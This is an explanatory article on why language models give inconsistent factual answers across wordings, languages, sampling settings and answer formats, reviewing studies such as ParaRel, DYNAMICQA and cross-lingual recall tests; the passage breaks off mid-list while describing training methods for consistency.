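# How a language model should act when its own knowledge is inconsistent

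## What it means for a model's knowledge to be inconsistent

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web, and it picks up facts from them, such as capitals, birth dates, and who wrote which book. People then use it as a reference work, but it has no page where each fact is written once, as an encyclopedia does, and its answer can depend on how somebody asks. To decide what an honest model should do when its information about a fact is inconsistent, we first need to know what that inconsistency is and what merely resembles it.

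In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, what date various accounts give for Marilyn Monroe's death. They asked with the model's reasoning mode off, so that it answered immediately, and with the mode on, so that it wrote out some working first. The main answer was 5 August 1962 both times. With reasoning off, the reply also included the claim that some biographies suggest 4 August. With reasoning on, the claim was that "no reputable sources report a conflicting calendar date". These replies cannot both be right about the sources, although nothing stored in the model had changed between them.

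A change of settings produced that split, but most research looks for splits elsewhere, including between wordings and between languages. A model may answer a question correctly, then fail when someone rephrases it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats this as a sign that the model's knowledge is unstable rather than missing. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) put the same questions to four models in six languages and found that the mix of answers shifted with the language, most for people's occupations and least for capital cities.

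Finally, a model's internal state can be inconsistent with the text it produces. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on contradictory biographies of invented people. The models' internal predictions grew steadily more confident through most of the computation and became uncertain only near the end. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes another experiment, in which a probe (a small classifier that reads a property such as truth from a model's internal state) was more accurate than the model's own answers, with a gap of 40%.

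### From training text to an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model. A prompt passes through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the output of the layer below. The intermediate results are the activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt. At the top of the stack every token in the vocabulary receives a raw score, its logit, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

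p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example "The capital of Hungary is", for which the likely continuation is Budapest. The program usually samples the next token, drawing one at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

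How often a model's answers reveal an inconsistency depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose a model is choosing between two dates, all other tokens have negligible probability, and the logits differ by 1 at the first token where the dates differ. At temperature 1, the model gives the more likely date 73% of the time and the other 27%. At temperature 0.5, the shares are 88% and 12%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the more likely date every time, although the logits are the same. Ten identical answers at temperature zero are therefore almost no evidence of how likely the other date is. To find out, a user has to sample repeatedly at a higher temperature and count how often each answer appears. The share of samples in which the model gives each distinct answer is called the answer distribution. Manev drew ten samples per question at each of two temperatures, 0.8 and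 1.2, for this reason.

The main phase of training adjusts a model's parameters to make each token in the training text slightly more probable given the text before it, without checking whether the text is correct. If 900 documents give one date and 100 give another in much the same words, the best prediction of that text keeps some probability on both. Xu and colleagues call this kind of disagreement in the training data the fundamental cause of conflict inside models. They also list random sampling and knowledge editing as causes, though random sampling seems to expose an existing conflict rather than create one. Knowledge editing alters a stored fact after training by changing a small part of the model, and the change may affect answers to some questions about the fact but not others.

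Pan and colleagues give the best evidence on how uneven coverage in documents affects a model's answers. They searched web pages that a standard quality filter had discarded, looking for facts on which the pages differed, and kept 1,094 questions for which independent sources supported both accounts. They then asked 32 models to answer from memory and explicitly told them to state every value they could recall if sources differed. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of questions, gave only one on 45.3%, and failed outright on 2.4%.

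The team also counted how many documents in a public web collection supported each account. When the rarer account had one standard deviation more documents (on a logarithmic scale), the share of answers that gave both accounts was 15 percentage points higher. When the more common account had more documents, outright failures were 10 points lower and one-sided answers were 14 points higher. These are associations, since developers rarely disclose their training data, and the public collection is only a stand-in for it. A one-sided answer also doesn't prove that the other account is missing from the model. Qwen3.5-4B left out 4 August with reasoning on but produced it with reasoning off.

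### What counts as an internal conflict

A model has an internal conflict, which researchers usually call an "intra-memory conflict", when its parameters hold inconsistent information about the same fact. Pham and colleagues define the term this way. Xu and colleagues define it by behaviour instead, as a model responding differently to inputs that differ in form but have the same meaning.

In practice, the definitions don't always cover the same cases. A model can store two dates and print the same one every time, as the temperature example shows, and its answers can vary for reasons unrelated to two stored facts. The definition by storage is more useful because it treats varying answers as evidence of a conflict, rather than as the conflict itself. Its drawback is that nobody can simply look up a fact in the parameters. *Hallucination-R1* uses inconsistency between paraphrases as a practical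 signal because finding out directly whether a model "knows" something is so hard.

When a model doesn't know a fact, its varying answers can easily be mistaken for conflicting knowledge. Suppose a model is asked ten times for the birth year of Frederick Douglass, which sources give as both 1817 and 1818. Six answers of 1818 and four of 1817 would suggest that it has stored two accounts, whereas ten answers scattered over thirty years would suggest that it never learned the year. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out the same problem for comparisons between languages in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, since a model's answers can differ across languages simply because it lacks the fact.

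Real cases are harder to interpret than the Douglass tally. Xu and colleagues cite work showing that models favour words that often occur together in the training text over correct answers, so a model that doesn't know a fact may still consistently give the same plausible guess. A consistent answer therefore doesn't prove that the model knows the fact, or that it hasn't also learned a conflicting answer.

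Context conflict is a clash between what the model has learned and what a document or user tells it in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues use a minimal version in which the prompt asserts that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Removing the assertion removes the conflict, so if the model's answers still disagree with each other, the assertion was not the cause.

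The same study shows why it is useful to check whether a model knows the fact at all. Some small models almost never gave the memorised author of a book once the prompt named a different one, which could look like deference to the prompt. But when the researchers asked without the false statement, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models (two families of older open models) named the right author 0% of the time, so the prompt had no memory to override. On world capitals, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more, so the false statement did conflict with what they had memorised. Even then, rephrasing the question changed the rate of memorised answers by as much as 95 percentage points in a single model, Qwen3-14B.

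A model whose knowledge is consistent can still give different answers to the same question if the question is ambiguous. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example "What is the occupation of George Washington?", which has two good answers because a jazz trombonist born in 1907 shared the president's name. A model that answers "president" on one occasion and "trombonist" on another holds two consistent facts about two people. The paper cites a study which found that over half of the natural questions in a standard question-answering setting were ambiguous, often because a name or an event could refer to more than one thing. It cites a separate study for questions whose answer depends on when or where they are asked.

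Facts that change over time are harder to classify. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training text ends before that final has a consistent but stale answer, which becomes a context conflict when someone pastes in a news report of the final. If the training data includes text from before and after the final, it contains both answers in the present tense, and a model that has not linked each answer to its dates has an internal conflict caused by the change in the world. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) states that changing facts and disputed facts should both produce conflict within memory.

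### Newton's two birthdays

Isaac Newton's birth date is 25 December 1642 in the Julian calendar and 4 January 1643 in the Gregorian calendar. Both dates refer to the same day. Pope Gregory XIII dropped ten days from the calendar in 1582 to bring it back into line with the seasons, but Protestant countries refused to follow, and England kept the Julian calendar until 1752. According to Linda Hall Library's *Isaac Newton*, Newton's birth records give Christmas Day, while a mathematician in France would have given 4 January. Historians now generally convert English dates from that period to the Gregorian calendar. *Errors in the Julian Calendar*, on the University of St Andrews' MacTutor history of mathematics site, gives both dates.

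Many documents give only one date for Newton's birth and don't name the calendar. *Albert Einstein*, a physics text about Einstein's great year of 1905, puts the birth on Christmas Day 1642 and notes the coincidence that Galileo died the same year. The years match only because the two dates come from different calendars. On the Gregorian calendar, which Italy already used, Newton was born in 1643.

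Training on text like this exposes a model to both dates many times, often without the detail that reconciles them. If the model has stored which calendar each date belongs to, its knowledge is consistent and the question simply has two correct short answers. Otherwise the dates conflict, and the model may even blend them into 25 December 1643, which is wrong on either calendar. The answer "25 December 1642" alone doesn't show which is the case. A test that accepts only one date would mark the other correct date as an error, and a researcher counting disagreements between repeated samples would record a conflict whether or not the model could explain it.

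Newton's case is not unusual. Manev's data include Boris Spassky, a Soviet-born chess champion who became a French citizen, so two nationalities are correct for him. Of the 32 models that Pan and colleagues tested, 18 gave both 26 and 27 August for Mother Teresa's birthday, usually explaining that she was born on the first date and baptised on the second. In other cases, only one account is correct. News reports of a 2012 vote in New Zealand's parliament gave both 78 and 80 votes in favour because officials corrected the tally, and no model produced both numbers.

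Pan and colleagues sorted their questions by the reason for the disagreement. Models gave both accounts on 38.9% of questions where the disagreement was about measurement or estimation, 30.5% where it was about scope or definition, 18.3% where it was about timing, and 18.0% where reports simply disagreed. These results don't clearly show that models retain two accounts better when an explanation joins them, because disagreements about timing often have such an explanation too.

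### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

The usual classification, from Xu and colleagues, sorts conflicts by where the two pieces of information are. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts the parameters, as in the London and Poland example. In an inter-context conflict, two pieces of material in the prompt contradict each other, whatever the model has learned. In an intra-memory conflict, which is the internal conflict defined above, both pieces of information are in the parameters.

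*Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models*, a 2023 survey, uses "internal conflict" for a clash between a model's memory and retrieved documents, which Xu and colleagues call a "context-memory conflict".

Conflicts involving the prompt have drawn the most attention because many products search for documents and give them to the model before it answers. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) attributes the field's focus on context-memory conflict to the rise of these retrieval systems. The retrieved documents often conflict with what the model has learned, or with each other. Liu and Roth cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google bring up conflicting evidence. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 examples of contradictory material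 in the prompt and found a consistent bias towards whichever evidence came earlier.

Researchers have studied conflict within a model's memory the least. Of the eleven datasets that Xu and colleagues list, five cover conflicts between context and memory, five cover conflicts within the context, and one covers conflicts within memory. Two years later, Pham and colleagues named only two notable earlier studies of conflict within memory. That count is a little low, because researchers have tested for years whether models give the same answer to reworded or translated questions, and Xu and colleagues class much of that work as intra-memory conflict. But few studies have traced the varying answers back to competing facts in the parameters. The one memory dataset on Xu and colleagues' list, ParaRel, tests whether a model consistently completes 328 human-written phrasings of factual statements.

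## Different answers to the same question in different words

Much of the research on rewording builds on ParaRel, a dataset that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). It covers 38 relations, such as the one between a television series and its network, and has several fill-in-the-blank sentences for each, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". The researchers tested BERT and related models from 2018 and 2019, which fill in a missing word rather than write text. For each fact, they compared every pair of phrasings, so eight phrasings made 28 comparisons. They measured consistency as the share of comparisons in which the model filled in the same word.

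The most consistent model, BERT-large, scored 61.1% on consistency, even though the researchers made the task easier by having it choose from a list of plausible answers. It was right 48.1% of the time on the standard phrasing, but right on every phrasing only 29.5% of the time. Part of the inconsistency came from guesswork, since consistency was 65.2% on facts that BERT-large got right in at least one phrasing and 48.1% on facts it never got right. Always giving the most common answer for the relation was perfectly consistent, but right only 23.1% of the time.

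### Paraphrase tests on newer models

Newer tests let the model write its answer freely. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had one model paraphrase the questions, threw out paraphrases that reused most of the original words, and ran two automatic checks that the meaning had survived. They then put the questions to 13 models with random sampling switched off. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 was right on 38.3% of the original questions and on 38.4% by majority vote across the wordings. These scores are nearly equal because gains and losses cancelled out. The vote differed from the original result on 13.9% of questions, and the wordings produced at least two different results on 29.7%.

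The "results" here are grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted), not answers, so two different wrong dates count as agreement, while a wrong date and a refusal count as disagreement even though they don't contradict each other. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), which asks for the same fact alone and inside a longer question, also treats two wrong answers as aligned even if they differ. Some paraphrases also change the question. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, human annotators confirmed 92–98% of the sampled pairs. If 4% of paraphrases change the question and each question has five, about 18% of questions have at least one faulty paraphrase, although the team's conclusions held up under stricter checking.

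Some models answered up to 30% more questions correctly when a correct answer to any wording counted than when only the original wording did. Faghih and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models know these answers but don't reliably retrieve them. That is probably true of many questions, but a model that is guessing is also more likely to be right at least once if it gets several attempts. When the researchers had models paraphrase a question before answering it, GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, mostly because it declined to answer less often. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

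How often a stronger model fails depends on how hard someone looks for a wording that causes errors. *Hallucination-R1* trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but cause errors, then tested them on questions that other models had answered correctly. With one paraphrase per question, GPT-5 lost 6–10% of its correct answers, depending on the dataset. With five, it got at least one wrong on 15–26% of questions, compared with 82–87% for the small model Qwen2.5-3B. Ordinary rewording changes answers less often. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), GPT-5.5 and four other models each gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs, though these were moral dilemmas and ten pairs is a very small sample.

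A model's activations may help predict whether a correct answer will become wrong when the question is reworded. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, recorded the activations just before each answer began. They measured how far these moved when the wording, format, context or language changed, relative to the usual distance between two different facts. They then looked at questions Qwen2.5-7B had first answered correctly and tested it with a type of change left out of the measurement. It still answered correctly 83.8% of the time on questions with steadier activations, compared with 66.3% on the rest. Larger models did not reliably have steadier activations.

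### Separating two kinds of uncertainty

Counting how often a new wording changes the answer doesn't show how uncertain the model was. Suppose a model answers A 51% of the time under one wording and 49% under another, and otherwise answers B. If sampling is switched off, so that the model always gives its most likely answer, its answer changes from A to B even though the two answer distributions are nearly identical. Sampling repeatedly under each wording solves this, because the total uncertainty can then be split into the uncertainty within each wording and the uncertainty caused by the change in wording.

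The measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples that give each distinct answer. It is 0 bits when every sample agrees and 1 bit when two answers are equally common. If each wording has equal weight in the pool, then

entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within each wording + disagreement between wordings

The last term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average distance of each wording's distribution from the pool. That distance is Σ p log₂(p/m), where m is an answer's share of the pool. Here is an example with three wordings:

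| | A | B | Entropy (bits) | Distance from pool (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Wording 2 | 90% | 10% | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Wording 3 | 10% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Pool | 63% | 37% | 0.95 | |

The average entropy within a wording is 0.47 bits and the average distance from the pool is 0.48, which add up to the pool's 0.95. About half the total is therefore conflict between wordings, which sampling a single wording cannot reveal. Someone who asked only the first wording, even a thousand times, would estimate the model's confidence in A at 0.9, but the pooled figure is 0.63. Whether 0.63 is high enough to answer depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

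If all three wordings gave A 63% of the time, the pooled answers would look the same, but the disagreement between wordings would be zero. Sampling any one wording would then reveal all the uncertainty.

The split shows whether the variation arises within wordings or between them, which is only a clue to its cause. A model that has stored two birth years may give them in the same proportions however the question is worded, and then all the uncertainty is within wordings. Disagreement between wordings can come from a paraphrase that changed the question's meaning. The result also depends on which wordings are included, and small samples exaggerate disagreement. With ten samples from each of three identical two-answer distributions, chance alone produces about 0.05 bits of disagreement. Researchers also apply the Jensen-Shannon divergence to answers in different languages.

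### Static, changing and disputed facts

If conflicting text causes internal conflict, that conflict should be worst for facts that appear in several versions. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 5,689 questions. Of these, 2,500 were about static facts, for which Wikidata (the database that accompanies Wikipedia) recorded no edits. Another 2,495 were about facts that had changed more than once. The remaining 694 were about disputed facts, taken from controversial Wikipedia articles where one editor had replaced a word and another had changed it back.

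The team measured conflict in two ways on three models of about 7 billion parameters. For semantic entropy, they sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how uncertain the model was across the groups. For their coherent persuasion score, they put a passage containing an answer into the prompt and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved. Some passages had the original answer replaced with a similar one.

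The paper's abstract reports more internal conflict for changing and disputed facts, but the entropy figures only partly support this. When the models were given no passage, disputed facts had the highest entropy in Llama-2 and Mistral but the lowest in Qwen2, and changing facts had lower entropy than static ones in Llama-2. The models also answered at most 13% of the static and changing questions correctly from memory, so much of the spread in their answers probably came from a lack of knowledge. The entropy score uses the probabilities of whole token sequences, so longer answers can raise it. The team used only one wording per question, so the score could not detect disagreement between wordings.

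The results on persuasion are clearer. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer in 78% of cases for static facts, 61% for changing facts and 64% for disputed ones. The other two models also switched most often on static facts, although for Qwen2 the gap between static and disputed facts was only two points. Among changing facts, those with more edits had lower persuasion scores in Llama-2 (correlation −0.27), whereas semantic entropy had almost no correlation with persuasion (0.003). So facts that change often seem harder to correct with a document, but how much a model's answers vary doesn't predict which facts will be hard to correct.

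Edit counts only roughly indicate what a model saw in training. Two studies from 2026 avoided them by adding conflicting claims to the training data. One is Pham and colleagues' work on contradictory biographies. In the other, *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, then continued training on text with a different answer. The models stopped producing the old cure. But when asked whether each cure was right, they could accept both, because the new text, like most news reports, didn't say that the old answer was wrong.

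Larger models show traces of this. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash to check which song held a given place in the US charts in a given week. Both were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than the song that had held that place a week earlier or later. The models may have stored the answers for several weeks without firmly linking each one to its date.

### Rejecting its own answer

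The experiment with the invented cure worked because producing an answer and checking one are different tasks, and a model can contradict itself from one to the other. Researchers call this the generator-validator gap. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Its most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit.

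Their other example is less convincing. The model answered that poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as the ending of "A poodle is a kind of". The natural ending is "dog", and a model can give a true answer a low probability because another true answer fits better.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that comparing yes-or-no verdicts on a model's top answer is too crude, because a model may give several answers similar weight. They take many candidate answers and correlate how strongly the model favours each one when producing an answer with how strongly it favours "yes" when checking it. Gemma-2-2B's correlation was 0.76 for categories like the olive example and 0.58 for synonyms. Training the model to rank answers the same way in both tasks raised the correlation for categories to 0.94, but its score for telling right categories from wrong ones when checking fell from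 97.0 to 93.5.

Models are sometimes better at checking an answer than recalling it. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Assuming its errors on the two scores are independent, Davidson and colleagues calculate that if two people each proposed a score and one was right, the model would accept both in about 10% of cases and neither in about 18%. Accepting both is a contradiction, but rejecting both isn't, since the real score could be a third one. A general tendency to say "yes" could cause the contradiction even if the model hadn't stored two scores. Other people proposed these scores, so the figures don't show how often GPT-5.4 would reject its own answers.

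### Affirming a claim and its negation

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, cites an experiment in which Llama-2 70B answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?". The model probably had not stored two views about albatrosses. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that, in everyday English, a question that begins "Is it not correct that" invites a yes. To avoid this problem, the study also uses questions that begin "Is it false that".

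Newer models still make mistakes with negation, even when the wording is clear. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) used questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which almost any city except Madrid is a correct answer. On questions that the models had answered correctly without the "not", GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. In the open models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in the original answer. This is strong evidence against a knowledge conflict, since a model with a competing answer in memory would have an alternative to give. Yoon and colleagues traced the failure in the open models to a mechanism that makes the original answer less likely and a favoured alternative more likely. If "Madrid" is likely enough to begin with, this mechanism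 is too weak to stop the model from repeating it.

Logic puzzles make it easier to separate negation from knowledge, because many of them supply their own premises. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 yes-or-no questions with four rewrites each. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the originals correctly, but it answered all five versions correctly for only 60.3% of the questions. If its errors had been independent and equally common in every version, that figure would have been about 95%. The model got 98.7% of pairs of original and rewrite right when the rewrite was in the passive voice, but only 72.4% when it was a contrapositive, which turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

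More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on all five versions to 85.4%, but left the larger GPT-5.4 at 86.6% because caution made that model inconsistent. It began to answer "Cannot be determined" to questions about "all" and "some" that did have an answer, and did so 119 times in 250 questions.

### Option order and answer format

In multiple-choice tests, a model's answer can also change when the options are shuffled. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how to separate a preference for certain letters from a wavering choice. Suppose every option appears equally often in every position. If the model always picks the same option for a question, that question adds equally to the totals for A, B, C and D. Any imbalance between the letters must come from questions where the choice changes, so

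overall letter imbalance = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model changes its chosen option. The positional skew is how unevenly the model picks letters on those questions, measured as a standard deviation. If 30% of questions flip and the skew is 10 percentage points, the overall imbalance is 3 points.

Across 41 model versions and 12 tests, the skew tracked the models' built-in preference for particular letters, which has nothing to do with the facts. The flip rate tracked accuracy and uncertainty, so it carries some information about what the models know. This fits a conjecture cited in *Bits or permutations?* (2026) that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top two or three options. Combining the answers from an ordering and its reverse reduces flips, but Ok and colleagues found that this is partly because the combined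 answers repeat the same wrong option.

Strong models are much less sensitive to the order of the options. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options on practice papers for the US law school entrance exam changed 0.5–6.2% of answers from leading models and 25–30% from small ones. The result also depends on how the tester reads the answer. *Bits or permutations?* cites a comparison in which written answers changed less under reordering than first-token probabilities did, so a tester who reads only those probabilities may record changes that a user would never see.

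To find out whether a disagreement comes from the model's knowledge, a tester can drop the answer options, ask for a written answer, avoid negation, and repeatedly sample answers to several paraphrases that have been checked for the same meaning. If the model had been favoring the letter B, the disagreement should largely disappear. If the same two answers keep coming back, as with Frederick Douglass's birth year, competing facts are the more likely explanation.

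## Different answers in different languages

Translating a question usually changes a model's answers more than rewording it does, because translation changes every word and sometimes the alphabet. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) asked the open model GLM-4.5-Air 250 factual questions, each in 11 English wordings and in 31 languages. The model got 70 questions right in every English wording, but none right in every language. This exaggerates the difference, since 31 versions give a model more chances to make a mistake than 11 do. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave both right and wrong answers to 125 questions across the English wordings and to 139 across the languages.

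### How a fact crosses from one language to another

Models can answer questions about a subject even in languages with almost no text about it. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about Pavagadh, a sacred hill in India. A model answered it correctly in almost every language tested, although only web pages in Hindi, English and Korean mention the hill.

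Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, traced how Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, carries facts between languages. They used the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last, to see what the model would answer at that point. When they asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the model went through roughly these steps:

1. It recognised the entity. The early layers turned the Chinese name for Canada into activations similar to those for the English name.
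2. It retrieved the fact. Around layer 9 the activations began to reflect the relation, "capital of", and between layers 12 and 28 the answer emerged. The logit lens showed it in English, as "Ottawa".
3. It produced words in the target language. The last few layers converted the answer into Chinese, but the model printed the Chinese name for Toronto.

The team inferred this order by comparing activations. Questions about the same relation but different countries had similar activations until layer 12, where the model began to settle on a particular answer. The same question in two languages had similar activations until layer 28.

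English made up about 90% of Llama 2's training text, which may be why its middle layers decode into English. The middle layers of BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced across languages, decode into a mixture of English, French, Spanish and other languages. So the shared representation is not simply English, even if English words are often its closest match.

### Where recall breaks down

Liu and colleagues tested the first step by asking 12 models to translate the names in each fact between 17 languages. Language pairs with better translations of the subject's name also had more consistent recall, with correlations above 0.7. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer in either direction, it recalled the fact correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

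Recognising the names isn't enough for consistent recall, though. Gemma 3 12B passed the translation test on over 99% of facts but recalled only 64% correctly in both languages. The translation test required only one successful translation out of four, and the recall measure counted even facts the model had never learned as inconsistent.

A small change to the prompt gives better evidence that unrecognised names cause some of the failures. When Liu and colleagues added the English name in brackets after the local one, accuracy rose from 43% to 56% in OLMo-2 13B, which was trained mainly on English, and from 73% to 76% in Gemma 3 12B.

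Unfamiliar scripts make names harder to recognise. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested five reasoning models on obscure local facts, each from a known source language. Accuracy was 12–13 percentage points higher when the question used the same script as the source language, after adjusting for the model, the source language and how well the model read the language of the question. After also adjusting for script, accuracy did not detectably depend on whether the two languages were related or even identical. Some of the gap may come from how the questions were translated, because translators don't always agree on how to spell an obscure name in another script.

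The same team then started each model's reasoning with the key name in its original spelling. This raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the others. Piratla and colleagues found a much larger effect when they put the original names into the questions. This recovered 60–70% of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models lost outside the source language.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, separated failures of retrieval from failures of output in Llama-3.2-3B. In 21.7% of the model's errors, the correct English answer was the top candidate in a middle layer, but the model did not produce it in the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer was never the top candidate.

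Wang and colleagues attribute most inconsistency to the output step, but they studied only questions the model had answered correctly in English. Lu and colleagues did not apply this restriction, so their 78.3% probably includes facts the model didn't know in any language. It also includes some facts the model did know, since retrieval improved when the prompt began with five solved examples in the same language.

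### How large the inconsistency is

Manev repeatedly sampled Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 and measured how far their answer distributions differed between languages, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. This is the square root of the divergence described earlier, and it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The average distance was 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. By type of fact, it was 0.41 for occupations, 0.40 for cities of origin, 0.36 for religions and 0.13 for capitals.

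Small samples exaggerate these distances, as they do between wordings. If a model gave each of two answers half the time in both languages, two batches of ten samples would still be about 0.15 apart on average. Manev argues that the differences are systematic because they appear at both temperatures, but sampling noise would appear at both temperatures too. It would also be larger for occupations than for capitals, because the model's answers vary more.

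Accuracy varies widely between languages too. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in ten languages, and the first part of its test set, CLEAR, asks questions without providing any documents. On 898 questions about people, places and works, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 59.9% of the time in English, 58.7% in German, 49.8% in Swahili, 42.2% in Bengali and 40.1% in Chinese. There is far more Chinese text than Swahili text online, but Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, as do most of the names in these questions. On yes-or-no questions that needed more reasoning, the same model's scores ranged only from 62.3% to 71.1%.

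The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and larger models are more consistent on easy facts. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the share of facts that Gemma 3 recalled correctly in both languages rose from 35% with 1 billion parameters to 64% with 12 billion. *Knowledge Localization* states that scaling has moved the inconsistency to new tasks rather than removed it, but it cites earlier work for this and does not compare model sizes itself. It did find much inconsistency on hard questions. Of 383 obscure questions asked in 12 languages, GLM-4.5-Air got 9 right in every language, 172 wrong in every language and 202 right in only some.

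### Random variation and stable disagreement

Kreeda Bharti is an Indian sports organisation founded in 1992, and only the Hindi Wikipedia has an article on it. Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right year in Hindi but often gets it wrong in Hebrew. It might favour a different year in Hebrew, which would be a stable disagreement between the two languages, or it might still favour 1992 but less strongly, so that random sampling produces more errors.

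Piratla and colleagues model the second possibility by multiplying all the logits by a number below 1, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. Suppose the right answer's logit is 3 points above each of four wrong answers in Hindi, and 1.5 points above them in Hebrew. The model then gives the right answer 83% of the time in Hindi and 53% of the time in Hebrew. Single samples from the two languages match only 46% of the time, even though the most likely answer is the same in both. If we instead take the most common of ten answers in each language, the two match about nine times in ten. If the most likely answer differed between the languages, taking more samples would make the most common answers match less often.

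The team ran this test on five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and multiple-choice questions that mixed languages. The answers in different languages converged as the team pooled more samples, up to ten. They estimate that 90–95% of the questions showed no stable disagreement, and suggest that faulty questions may explain some of the rest. For the Wikipedia questions, they measured disagreement by the distance between numerical representations of the answers' meaning, which could miss a small difference such as one wrong digit. The estimate covers only languages that are reasonably common in the training text.

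This is compatible with the effect of script. A model that only partly recognises a name may still favour the right answer, but less strongly, and its errors will then look random. *Large Reasoning Models* also reports that answers to the same question varied much more from run to run in languages with little training text.

Switching off random sampling can make the variation look like a stable disagreement. At its default temperature, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave years for Kreeda Bharti that averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. At temperature zero, it gave 1986 every time. CLEAR used a temperature of 0.01, so we can't tell from its scores how much of the gap between languages pooling would remove.

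### When both answers are right

Some stable differences between languages are not errors. A person asking which number to dial for an ambulance needs 112 in Germany and 911 in the United States, and a model may reasonably guess the country from the language. That guess can be wrong, since many German speakers live outside Germany, so a full answer has to say which country the number is for.

Manev deliberately chose types of fact that can have several correct answers, and included disputed territories, so a switch between Boris Spassky's two nationalities counts as inconsistency in the distances. A switch from "Christianity" in one language to "Catholicism" in another may count too, even though both can be true of the same person. To find the errors, a tester has to check whether both answers can be true, and whether the question left out a place, a date or a definition.

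The remaining disagreements may reflect sources that contradict each other. If Bulgarian and English sources credit an invention to different people, a model may repeat whichever claim is more common in the language of the question. Choosing one language's answer for every user would hide the dispute.

### Training for consistency

To compare ways of training models to be more consistent, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, built a set of 58,807 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters: OLMo-2, which learned mainly from English, and the more multilingual Qwen2.5. They compared four methods:

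- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the correct answer in each language separately.
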